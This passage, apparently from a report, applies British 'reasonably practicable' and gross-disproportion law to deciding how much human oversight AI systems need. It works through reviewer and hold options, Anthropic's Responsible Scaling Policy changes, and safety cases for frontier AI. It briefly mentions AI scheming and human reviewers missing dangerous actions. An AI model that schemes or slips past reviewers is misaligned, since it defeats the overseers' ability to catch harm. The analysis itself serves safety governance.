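The rule has more effect when some activities are riskier than others. Suppose a tenth of the approvals are for high-risk medicines, and these cause 80% of the deaths. One reviewer checking only those approvals would have about nine minutes' work an hour. With a 30-minute hold on them and the same 75% detection rate, there would be 0.08 deaths a year, compared with 0.10 under Option B and 0.05 under Option C. This would cost about £332,000, assuming the cost of slower service is proportional to the number of approvals held. Ruling out Option C on cost would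 therefore not rule out this cheaper arrangement.

### Delayed benefits to the public

Oversight can also deprive the public of benefits. If an AI system reads medical scans and every result must wait for a human reviewer, the hospital may treat fewer patients, or treat them later. A designer could argue that these losses should count against requiring human review, since a safety law that denies people treatment defeats its own purpose.

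The regulators' rules exclude costs to third parties. Passenger Focus told ORR it was odd to count safety benefits to third parties but not costs to them. ORR replied that the legal test compares the duty-holder's net costs with the safety benefits to society. There is a reasonable case for ORR's position. Asquith's test concerned the sacrifice the mine owner would have to make, and a company that wants to avoid a precaution could easily claim that the public would suffer from it.

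The objection still has force, because the rule can make a wasteful measure look cheap. A 24-hour hold on every repeat prescription might cost the operator very little, especially if patients had no other service to use. But it would add 4.8 million hours of waiting a year, worth about £15 million at £3.20 an hour. A social cost-benefit analysis would include that sum, because it counts costs and benefits to everyone. Leaving it out does not lead to an absurd result here, because reviewers gain almost nothing from a hold longer than 30 minutes. It could do so for a system where each extra hour of checking kept finding a few more errors.

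### When the hold itself does harm

Delay that injures or kills people does count, as a reduction in the safety benefit. HSE calls this a transfer of risk and has different rules depending on whether the same hazard causes the new harm. If a factory installs a fan that blows fumes out of the workshop into the street, the same fumes now threaten the public, so the duty-holder subtracts the added public risk from the benefit to workers. Scaffold fans, platforms that catch falling objects, protect people below, but the scaffolders who install them could fall. Falling from a height is a different hazard, so the duty-holder must control it separately. If the risk to the scaffolders is still greater than the risk to the public after both are properly controlled, the duty-holder should not install the fans.

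The rule that applies to a hold depends on how we describe the hazard. If the hazard is "patients come to harm through their prescriptions", it covers both late and wrong medicines. Suppose the hold in Option C causes 0.02 deaths a year, or one for every ten million approvals. Option C prevents 0.13 deaths a year compared with Option A, so subtracting the 0.02 leaves a net benefit of 0.11 deaths prevented a year.

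If the hazard is "patients take the wrong medicine", missing a dose is a different hazard. The designer counts the full 0.13 but must reduce the new risk as far as reasonably practicable, perhaps by letting reviewers see the most urgent prescriptions first or by arranging emergency supplies. The hold would still go ahead, because 0.02 is much smaller than 0.13. The second approach is more useful to a designer because it requires a remedy for the late medicines, while the subtraction alone would let the designer accept them.

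Counting the harm from waiting can also change how long the hold should be. With two reviewers, a 30-minute hold leaves 0.05 deaths a year from dangerous approvals and a 15-minute hold leaves 0.06. If deaths from waiting rise in proportion to the length of the hold, the 30-minute hold adds 0.02 deaths a year and the 15-minute hold adds 0.01. The total is then 0.07 deaths a year for either hold, but patients wait half as long with the shorter one.

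Delayed treatment can count under the British test only as harm to health and safety, so inconvenience and lost economic growth do not count. That harm gets full weight, because each death that the delay causes offsets one that the reviewers prevent.

### The competition argument

Designers sometimes argue that restraint achieves nothing if their rivals show none. They say customers will move to a faster, less carefully designed product, so the careful company loses its market and the public is no safer.

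ORR counts continuing revenue losses that result from a measure as a cost, so a designer may include the profit it loses when customers leave because of a hold. It may not argue that the loss would put it out of business, since the regulators ignore viability. For risks that the 1974 Act covers, the designer's British rivals have the same duty, so customers can leave for a less careful service only if that rival is breaking the law or operating beyond the law's reach.

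Harm done by rivals does not count on either side of the comparison. HSE limits the assessment to risks that duty-holders can control, or whose consequences they can mitigate, through their own undertaking. The designer does not control a rival's system, and the rival is responsible for that system's safety.

Even if the rival's harm did count, many customers would have to leave before extra oversight made things worse. Suppose that patients who dislike the 30-minute hold switch to a service with no oversight, which would cause 0.20 deaths a year if it handled all the approvals. Option C would then lead to more deaths overall than Option A only if more than about 87% of patients left. Option B is safer than A, so C would lead to more deaths than B if more than one-third left. To reject C on this ground, the designer would need evidence that this many patients would switch because of a half-hour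 wait.

This calculation assumes that each customer who stays is safer because of the designer's care. That is not true of every danger. If a poorly protected AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, one careless developer might be enough to cause the disaster, however few customers it had. The competition argument is best known for its use with risks of this kind.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

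Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

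Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as its main reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case that others should act. It said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritizing competitiveness. It also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections it expected to need, and cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

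Not all of these reasons would succeed under the British test. A precaution that nobody can take is not reasonably practicable, so the point about state hackers would succeed, but only for the security needed to stop them. Uncertainty about the danger would not excuse a duty-holder, because the duty-holder carries the burden of proof. The political climate has no bearing on what a measure costs. Anthropic says it introduced its current protections against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs", which would make it very hard to argue for dropping them. Version 3.0 commits the company to maintaining or improving those protections.

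Version 3.0 also sets rules for marginal risk analysis, the argument that the risks from Anthropic's models are relatively lower given the risks that other developers' models unavoidably pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. A British duty-holder could not use marginal risk as a defence, because a rival's dangerous system does not make its own any safer.

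An appendix explains how competitors' behaviour affects whether Anthropic will delay. It calls a model "highly capable" if it could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. The British presumption in favour of adopting a safety measure is stricter than this.

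Critics objected mainly to the loss of an unconditional promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, called the move to a conditional policy "massive". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The policy's original purpose makes the criticism more serious. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says one goal was to make developers work urgently on reducing risks. A company that must stop until its protections are ready has a strong reason to hurry, but that reason weakens if a careless competitor's behaviour can release the company from the obligation. Anthropic would reply that the old promise might have required something no company could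 do alone, and that a promise a company cannot keep also gives it little reason to hurry.

Anthropic has not restored the promise in later versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and version 3.2 gave the Trust power to approve external reviewers (Anthropic 2026, change log). Version 3.4 keeps the commitments about competitors and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases those commitments do not cover.

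Other developers have made the same argument. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow development unless regulators acted.

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 suggests that a company has more room for restraint than this implies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that month it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. This appears to satisfy the first half of the commitment for a company in the lead. The second half, clear evidence that no competitor is close, would be hard to satisfy when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. The written policy therefore probably did not require a delay. Anthropic nevertheless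 put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. But six weeks is a short test, and a company near the front can delay more easily than one struggling to catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a leading company can also get its rivals to adopt safer practices, because job candidates and customers favour careful companies. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (again as thezvi) argues that the harm outweighs the benefit, since rivals copy the speed along with the safety practices, which he considers inadequate. If he is right, a company that uses competition as an excuse not to slow down is helping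 to create the pressure it cites. Amodei proposes legislation that would apply to all frontier developers and include limits on the pace of development. Such a law would remove much of the competitive cost of restraint within the country that passed it, but not the competition from companies abroad.

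## Weighing cost against risk: the test of gross disproportion

Option C of the prescription example would prevent 0.13 more deaths a year than Option A and cost £880,000 more. The designer has one figure in lives and the other in pounds. HSE makes them comparable by putting a money value on each death prevented and then dividing the cost by the value of the benefit:

Ratio = extra cost per year ÷ (deaths prevented per year × value of preventing a fatality)

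The duty-holder may refuse a measure only if the ratio of its cost to its safety benefit exceeds the disproportion factor, the threshold for gross disproportion. With a factor of 3, the duty-holder must spend up to £3 for every £1 of safety benefit. The value of preventing a fatality is the sum officials use for avoiding one statistical death, for example by removing a one-in-a-thousand risk of death from each of a thousand people.

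### The disproportion factor

According to HSE, the factor can be any number from 1 upwards, and it should rise with the frequency and severity of the harm. A factor below 1 would let a duty-holder refuse a measure that cost less than the value of the deaths it prevented. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for companies that run Britain's onshore pipelines, calls this "a bias against safety".

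The disproportion factors in common use come from nuclear power. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE traces them to its submission to the Sizewell B inquiry, which it dates to 1987. The submission proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from these figures, and its inspectors of other hazardous installations use similar ones.

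These factors are only rules of thumb. HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no formula of its own and judges each case separately. Industries can therefore choose different factors. UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to any pipeline operator that has not already set its own. If a safety measure for workers costs four times as much as its benefit is worth, the Sizewell figures would excuse an employer from adopting it, but UKOPA's factor would not excuse a pipeline operator that follows it.

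HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with an expected life of 25 years and a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Using 2003 values, which put each death at £1,336,800, HSE multiplies the monetary value of the casualties by the annual chance and by 25 years. The total benefit of removing the risk is £9,283, of which deaths make up £6,684. HSE thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely here, so it might be reasonably practicable for the company to spend up to about £93,000. A company that wanted a lower limit would have to justify a smaller factor.

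The ceiling for preventing 20 deaths is only £93,000 because the chance of the explosion over the plant's whole life is one in 4,000. The ceiling is proportional to that estimate, so if the true chance were ten times higher, at one in 10,000 a year, the company might have to spend £930,000.

HSE does not accept such a calculation as the whole argument that a risk is ALARP, or as a justification for an intolerable risk or "evidently poor engineering". A duty-holder also cannot use it to avoid established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective.

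### Starting from the safest option

HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which covers design, advises duty-holders to start with the safest practicable option and adopt it unless they can show that it is not reasonably practicable. If they can show that, they should consider the next safest option, and continue until they reach one they cannot rule out. A designer following this advice would work down from the safest system, rather than start with the cheapest and add oversight until the next addition looked too expensive.

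With perfect information, working upwards and working downwards could lead to the same option, but they differ when the evidence is poor. A designer who works upwards can stop because nobody has proved that a second reviewer would help, but one who works downwards has to show that the second reviewer is not worth the money. Missing evidence then counts in favour of keeping the reviewer.

HSE sees no general duty to record every option considered, but it doubts that anyone could show a risk is ALARP without referring to the options they discarded. According to HSE, working down the list also reveals "step changes", where the risk or the cost jumps between one option and the next, and such a jump strongly indicates where to stop.

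### The prescription example completed

In the prescription example, the designer starts with Option C, then considers B, then A. The table uses a round value of £2 million for each death avoided and compares B and C, the more expensive options, with A.

| Option | Extra cost per year over A | Extra deaths prevented per year | Value of those deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | £280,000 | 0.08 | £160,000 | 1.75 |
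| C | £880,000 | 0.13 | £260,000 | 3.4 |

With a factor of 2 or 3, the designer can refuse C but must then build B. With a factor of 10, the designer must build C. Option A is compulsory whatever the factor, because it costs £20,000 and prevents deaths valued at £40,000.

The choice of factor therefore determines whether the system has one reviewer or two. A patient's annual risk without oversight is 12 in a million, which falls between the low and high public risks in the Sizewell figures, in a band from 1 to 100 in a million. If the factor rises evenly from 2 to 10 across this band, it is about 2.9 for this risk. If it rises evenly on the logarithmic scale that engineers often use for risks, it is about 6.3. The designer could refuse Option C with the first factor but not the second, and HSE's guidance does not specify which scale to use. A cautious designer would assume the higher factor,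 since HSE expects the duty-holder to justify the lower one.

### Which option to compare with

Option C looks much worse when the designer compares it with B instead of A, which has no oversight. Moving from B to C costs an extra £600,000 and prevents 0.05 deaths, valued at £100,000, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 6. Moving from A to C costs £900,000 and prevents deaths valued at £300,000, a ratio of 3. With a factor of 5, the designer would have to build C if the comparison started from A but could refuse if it started from B.

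HSE's wording does not settle which is right. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from HSE's hazardous installations directorate, compares costs and benefits "relative to the baseline risk". For an existing plant, the baseline is usually the plant as it stands. UKOPA likewise subtracts the expected casualties after a measure from those before it. A system that has not been built yet has no existing state to use as a baseline.

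The case for comparing C with B is that the designer is choosing between them. A designer who already intends to provide one reviewer and a five-minute hold gets only the extra 0.05 for the next £600,000. Comparing C with A makes the expensive second reviewer look better value than it is, because the comparison also counts the cheap and effective first one. HSE's interest in step changes between options also supports comparing neighbouring options.

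The objection to this method is that a designer can exploit it. A designer could use B to make C look extravagant and then refuse B as well. The remedy is to let B serve as the baseline only if the designer is actually going to build it. A designer who opposes a second reviewer can also insert a slightly cheaper option just below C, so that C appears to add almost nothing. This is harder to prevent, because the added option may be a good one.

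The earlier option of one reviewer who checks only high-risk medicines is an example of this. It would leave 0.08 deaths a year and cost £332,000. It is safer than B and costs £32,000 more, while the additional deaths it prevents compared with B are valued at £40,000. A designer who had ruled out C would consider this option before B. Its ratio against A is about 1.6, so with a factor of 2 the designer would have to adopt it. The ratio for C, measured against this option, rises to about 9.5. The answer depends on who draws up the list of options, so a regulator should check the list for missing options before checking the arithmetic. The rest of the example keeps to A, B and C.

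### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs one at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. HSE usually expects it from a duty-holder who claims that a measure costs too much. The table shows this analysis for the prescription example.

| Change to the example | B against A | C against A | C against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| HSE's current value for a death | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
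| Leave out the £320,000 for slower service | 1.75 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Subtract 0.02 deaths caused by Option C's hold | 1.75 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Double the rate of dangerous errors | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Reviewers spot 50% of errors, not 75% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Queueing estimate for B (0.13 deaths left) | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| One in ten non-fatal errors causes serious illness | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The official value in the second row comes from HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which puts a workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is the human cost and the rest is financial, such as lost output. With this value, the ratio for C against A is 2.99, just low enough for a factor of 3 to make C compulsory, so a small change in the value of a death can reverse the decision. UKOPA raises HSE's 2001 figure in line with retail prices to about £2.5 million, and treats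 that as a minimum.

The £320,000 matters more, because without it a factor of 3 makes Option C compulsory. Subtracting the deaths caused by waiting has the opposite effect, raising the ratio for C to 4.0 against A and 10.0 against B. The second ratio equals the highest Sizewell factor.

The last row adds serious illness, because HSE expects a duty-holder to count injuries and illness as well as deaths. Until now the example has treated 99 of every 100 dangerous errors as harmless. Suppose one in ten of them makes a patient seriously ill. HSE values a case of ill health with a week or more off work at £51,100. Option C would prevent about 1.3 more such cases a year than Option A, which brings C's ratio below 3.

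When reviewers detect less, the designer can justify refusing more safety measures. At the 13.6% detection rate that Anthropic measured, the extra cost of C over A would be about 60 times the benefit, and no disproportion factor in use would make C compulsory. But a designer who is responsible for the poor detection should not be able to cite reviewers' mistakes as the reason for having fewer reviewers. The safest-option-first procedure deals with this if the list of options includes a better screen or a lighter caseload, either of which may cost far less than a second reviewer.

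HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the duty-holder has used the extreme value, HSE does not consider a ratio a compelling reason to refuse a measure if it exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin. If the prescription figures are uncertain by a factor of 3, a designer with a disproportion factor of 2 would need a ratio of at least 6 to refuse C with confidence, and one with a factor of 3 would need at least 9. C's ratio against A is only 3.4. The designer could still refuse C, but only after showing that the inputs were already cautious or that the real uncertainty was smaller.

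The rule only partly answers the more general complaint that multiplying rough guesses by a round number gives a false impression of accuracy. Two designers could both follow HSE's method, make defensible assumptions and get ratios of 1.7 and 5.5 for the same option. HSE responds by asking for cautious inputs and more analysis where the risk is higher, and by never treating the calculation as decisive on its own. This protects the public when the estimates are poor, but it means the designer cannot rely on the calculation for a firm answer.

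Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at HSE, try to build the uncertainty into the calculation in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* They define model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong outputs. As a warning, they quote an official review of the 2008 banking crisis, which found that mathematical sophistication had ended up "providing false assurance". Their example, an AI model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds, amounts to a decision about human oversight. The options are to have an inspector check every image for £350, to rely on the model alone, or to send the inspector only the images in which the model detects serious damage.

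The third option, sending only suspicious images to the inspector, was cheapest for sound welds, at about £44 an image. Having the inspector see every image was best for defective welds, because a missed defect can cause a costly failure. If the three types of defect were equally common, the third option would be better overall when more than about 84.5% of welds were sound. In the test, the model labelled 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as having no anomaly, and the inspector would never see those images under the third option. The comparison assumes a perfect inspector, which is described in the paper as unrealistic.

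Di Francesco and colleagues then ask how much more testing the model needs. They replace its measured error rates with a range of plausible rates and calculate how much the company would save, on average, if it learned the true rates before choosing the best option. For 100 images of welds with one type of defect, that knowledge is worth at most £5,107. If testing costs more than that, they treat the model risk as ALARP.

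This is a useful way to decide whether to measure something, but its threshold is lower than HSE's, because stopping when the cost exceeds the benefit means using a disproportion factor of 1. If the whole benefit counted as safety, the company might have to spend up to about £15,000 on testing with a factor of 3, or about £51,000 with a factor of 10. The actual limits would be lower because some of the benefit is avoided repair costs, which HSE would deduct from the cost of the measure instead of multiplying by the factor.

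### Whether "gross" is the law

Using any factor above 1 depends on the word "gross", which Lord Justice Asquith used in *Edwards*. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor writing in the health and safety magazine *SHP*, argue that there is no basis in law or logic for setting the threshold so high. They point out that *Edwards* was a civil claim and that the court never had to apply the test to real figures.

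They rely mainly on *Marshall v Gotham*, which the House of Lords decided in 1954. ICLR's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1954) records that marl fell from the roof of a mine and killed a workman. It fell because of slickenside, a smooth, slippery surface in the rock. The owners had to make the roof secure "so far as may be reasonably practicable". They had tested it by tapping but had not propped it. The House of Lords found for the owners. Lord Oaksey asked whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved", without adding "grossly". Lord Reid said that a practicable precaution must be taken unless that would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. According to Elliott and Appleby, none of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion", although two referred to Asquith's judgment. One of the five judges, Lord Tucker, had sat with Asquith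 in *Edwards*.

The most direct criticism of the gross disproportion test came in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* in 2011, a case about knitting workers who had lost some of their hearing. Lord Mance, who was in the majority, called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The two dissenting judges referred to the test. Lord Mance's remark does not seem to have decided the case, however. *Case Comment* (Woods, 2011) explains that the Supreme Court divided three to two on whether the employers had met the standards of their time on noise.

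Other decisions support the stricter reading. Old Square Chambers' *Being Reasonable* (2020) lists *Hawkes v Southwark* (1998) among the cases that adopted Asquith's test. Parklane Plowden's *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd* summarises a 2020 appeal in which the High Court said the trial judge should have asked whether a safety measure would have been grossly disproportionate, not merely whether it was proportionate. Mr Justice Martin Spencer also quoted a passage from Lord Reid in *Marshall* that Elliott and Appleby leave out. Lord Reid said that because lives may be at stake, a court should not lightly hold that taking a practicable precaution is unreasonable. So even *Marshall* gives safety more weight than cost, although it does not quantify the difference.

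Elliott and Appleby also argue that a criminal conviction should require a worse failure than a civil claim. Neither the cost of preventing a death nor the benefit is known exactly, so they would treat each as a spread of possible values. A civil court would use the middle of the spread. A criminal court would have to be sure, so it would convict only if the measure were very cheap for the deaths it prevented. They suggest a criminal limit of a third of the official value of a death, or about £670,000 if that value is £2 million. The log and stop switch in Option A cost £1 million for each death they prevent, so a designer who left them out would commit no crime under this limit.

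Their own account of the law reveals a weakness in the argument. Once the prosecution has shown that people were exposed to a risk, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. The prosecution does not have to prove the comparison of cost and benefit beyond reasonable doubt, so doubt about the figures should count against the employer. Their stronger point is that "gross" is vague. They cite two parliamentary committees that worried about unclear concepts of this kind. One committee feared that such concepts would make officials excessively cautious.

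Parliament or ministers could end the dispute. The law firm Burges Salmon's commentary, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, describes a report that recommends changing the legal test to whether a measure is proportionate. If a court or minister adopted that test and treated "proportionate" as a ratio of no more than 1, the designer of the prescription system could leave out both reviewers and keep only the log and stop switch. Until then, a designer who uses a factor of 1 is taking a legal risk, because the 2020 decision and HSE's guidance both support a higher factor.

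### Catastrophic harm with an unknown probability

The prescription system kills, at worst, one patient at a time, and often enough for someone to estimate the rate. Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, worry about enormous harms that have never happened. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) consider how to deal with such harms in a safety case, a written and evidenced argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They note that a risk assessment combines probability with severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite, and so would the risk.

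They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may deploy the system once the cost of further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This does not work arithmetically. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it, and ALARP would require the developer to keep spending for ever. The method needs a finite figure for the harm, however large.

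Even when the harm is finite, its probability is still unknown. Suppose an AI system could cause an accident that killed a million people, and a control would halve the chance. If the chance is one in 10,000 a year, the control prevents 50 expected deaths a year, worth £100 million, and with a factor of 10 the developer might have to spend up to £1 billion a year on it. If the chance is one in ten million, the limit is £1 million a year. Sensitivity analysis helps little when the highest plausible probability is a thousand times the lowest.

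The developer can instead calculate the probability below which the control stops being compulsory. If the control costs £10 million a year, that threshold is one in a million. Since the burden of proof is on the duty-holder, a developer would need evidence that the yearly chance was below that to refuse the control. Nobody could get such evidence from experience with a new kind of system, so the developer would have to take the precaution. UKOPA reaches a similar result for pipelines. If nobody can assess the safety benefit with enough certainty, it tells operators to fall back on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is not a sufficient reason for doing nothing.

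British law does not require a developer to pay to prevent every terrible accident that someone can imagine. In *R v Chargot* (2009), which Elliott and Appleby quote, Lord Hope said that the 1974 Act is directed at material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. In the Court of Appeal in *Marshall*, Lord Justice Jenkins likewise rejected the idea that a mine owner must provide every support that engineering allows, and limited the duty to what appeared necessary on the best assessment beforehand. A developer could therefore ignore a far-fetched accident, but it could not easily dismiss a danger that its own safety policy describes and that it already spends money to control.

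Even then, the method becomes less conclusive as the cost rises. If the control cost £10 billion a year, the developer would only have to show that the chance was below one in 1,000, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether it had done so. The result would then depend mostly on how cautious the person doing the calculation was.

Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about the record that a developer should keep. They argue that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests, while safety engineers document decisions from the start of design to the system's retirement. They want developers to record each hazard, what they did to remove or reduce it, and the residual risk, meaning the risk left after those measures. Their example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A training method cut the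 rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer may then accept the remaining risk.

Under the British test, the developer would also have to justify stopping there by naming the next measure it considered and showing that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. That is difficult for scheming because the rate at which a model schemes in tests is not the rate at which it would cause harm. To apply the formula, somebody would have to estimate how often a scheming model would get the chance to do damage, how often people would stop it in time, and how many people it would hurt if they did not.

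## Good practice as the minimum, and reducing oversight later

Few duty-holders have to estimate the chance of a rare event. HSE thinks it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a duty-holder does with relevant good practice, meaning the controls HSE already accepts for that hazard. The duty-holder must adopt those controls first and cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid them. It weighs cost against risk only when deciding whether to do more.

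A duty-holder who follows good practice rarely needs to reassess the risk, the cost and what is technically feasible, because the people who established the practice have already considered them. The legal duty remains, however, and good practice may not cover every risk. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a guide for inspectors, gives the example of hazards that could harm many people at once in circumstances outside the scope of the good practice. The duty-holder must then look for further measures, as with a new technology that has no standard yet.

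### Good practice, common practice and best practice

A control counts as good practice once HSE has "judged and recognised" it as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. Approved Codes of Practice carry the most weight. If prosecutors prove that a defendant did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the defendant at fault unless they complied with the law in some other way. HSE may also recognise its own guidance, standards from bodies such as ISO, guidance from trade associations, and even unwritten practices if they are well defined and established.

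Common practice is what most companies do. HSE warns that even a universal practice may not reduce risk far enough, and ORR tells its staff to challenge industry standards when the evidence shows that they fall short. If every maker of coding agents asked users to approve each command, Anthropic's finding that testers let most dangerous commands through would give a regulator a good reason to reject that practice as inadequate.

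Best practice usually means a standard above the legal minimum. A few companies may adopt one to protect their reputation or because they agreed it with their staff, but this does not oblige others to follow. HSE tells inspectors not to enforce such a standard until it has evaluated the standard and recognised it as good practice, a process that includes discussion with employers, trade unions and suppliers. Recognition may come when the technology gets cheaper or when new evidence shows that the hazard is worse than people thought.

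In the prescription example, HSE's recognition of a measure as good practice can override the cost-benefit calculation. Suppose one company chooses to run Option C, with two reviewers and a 30-minute hold. A rival that can justify a disproportion factor of 3 may still refuse to do the same, because Option C's ratio of cost to benefit is 3.4. If HSE then recognised Option C as good practice for such systems, the rival would have to provide it or something at least as effective.

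A system that is still being built has no existing version to serve as a baseline, so HSE compares further measures with an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. The ratio for Option C would be 6 if good practice were Option B, but 3.4 if it were Option A. A higher minimum can therefore make it easier to refuse the next improvement.

HSE also says that good practice should rely as much as possible on removing the hazard and on physical engineering controls, and as little as possible on procedures that people have to follow. Human review of an AI system's output is one such procedure. A standard for the prescription system that met HSE's criteria would probably first require that the system be unable to approve certain doses automatically, and then specify the number of reviewers.

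### Baker v Quantum Clothing

The leading modern case on how far following an accepted standard protects a company when people are harmed is *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the hearing-loss claim in which Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment, Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory where, from 1971 to 1989, the noise over an eight-hour day was between 85 and 90 decibels. She lost some of her hearing, although her employer had stayed within the 90-decibel limit recommended by a 1972 government code of practice.

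She sued for negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The trial judge held that an average employer could rely on the code until 1988, when a proposed European directive with a lower limit became generally known. He allowed two more years to introduce protection, so such employers were not liable before 1990. The Court of Appeal instead dated liability under the Act from January 1978, and according to Woods it thought six to nine months was long enough to introduce protection.

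The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three to two. The majority described the code as clear, official guidance that a reasonable employer could rely on, and held that both "safe" and "reasonably practicable" depend on the knowledge and standards of the time. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. They thought that by 1976 the code and other published material should have alerted employers to the danger below 90 decibels, and that ear protection would not have cost much.

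Two of the companies lost this protection earlier because they understood by the beginning of 1983 that noise between 85 and 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing. The court held that they were potentially liable from 1985, five years before the average employer. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* objects that this treats an employer who investigates a risk more harshly than one who does nothing. It also notes that five of the nine judges who considered the case would have found for Mrs Baker.

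This objection matters for AI oversight because a company learns how badly its reviewers perform only by testing them. If an operator plants errors among real cases and finds that reviewers miss half of them, it can no longer defend itself by relying on a general standard based on reviewers catching most errors, whereas an operator that never runs the test keeps that defence for longer. Under Baker, complete ignorance is no excuse, since even the average employer had to act on what was generally known, but companies still have a reason to leave the testing to somebody else.

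Unlike an AI designer, the employers in Baker also had a figure in the 1972 code that they could compare with noise measurements from their factories.

### What good practice exists for AI oversight

In 2024, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology published *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, guidance on using AI where a failure could injure people. Its working group, which included former HSE and nuclear inspectors, writes that there are "no generally agreed norms" for good safety practice in AI. The group warns that following the guidance alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

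The chapter on human factors gives designers a useful list. Supervisors should understand how the machine works and get adequate information in time to keep it safe. They should need as little knowledge as possible of how the AI processes data to understand its warnings. People who supervise a largely autonomous system get little practice at running it, so they need training for abnormal conditions. Every foreseeable failure should have a human response that makes the system safe "in sufficient time to avoid an accident". This is the timeliness factor from the risk formula, and the designer still has to work out how much time is sufficient.

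A more recent document comes from nuclear power. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is a report that the safety consultancy wrote for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which published it in March. It gives three main factors for deciding how much human oversight a system needs:

| Factor | How it affects oversight |
|---|---|
| How critical the function is | Oversight should be proportionate to the risk if the AI fails and to how well the rest of the system can tolerate the failure |
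| How autonomous the AI is | More autonomy makes failures harder for people to detect and control, so the designer may have to reduce it |
| How people interact with the AI | The screens, logs and procedures limit how well an operator can question the system and diagnose a fault |

Adelard distinguishes three levels of oversight. With a "human in command", the AI acts only when asked, and only on specified tasks. With a "human in the loop", people mediate all or key decisions. With a "human on the loop", a person supervises and steps in when necessary. Adelard considers the human in the loop the most realistic level for nuclear uses, but warns that it may not suit systems that make rapid decisions or process large volumes of data.

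Adelard gives no numerical thresholds for the three factors. It does not say how likely a dangerous failure must be before a person has to approve each action, or how many actions one person can supervise. On autonomy, it says a risk-benefit analysis should determine whether to scale the system back, so the designer must still do the weighing that good practice normally replaces. It also lists how to help operators detect AI errors as a subject for further research. ONR commissioned and published the report, but that does not mean the regulator accepts following it as enough to satisfy the law.

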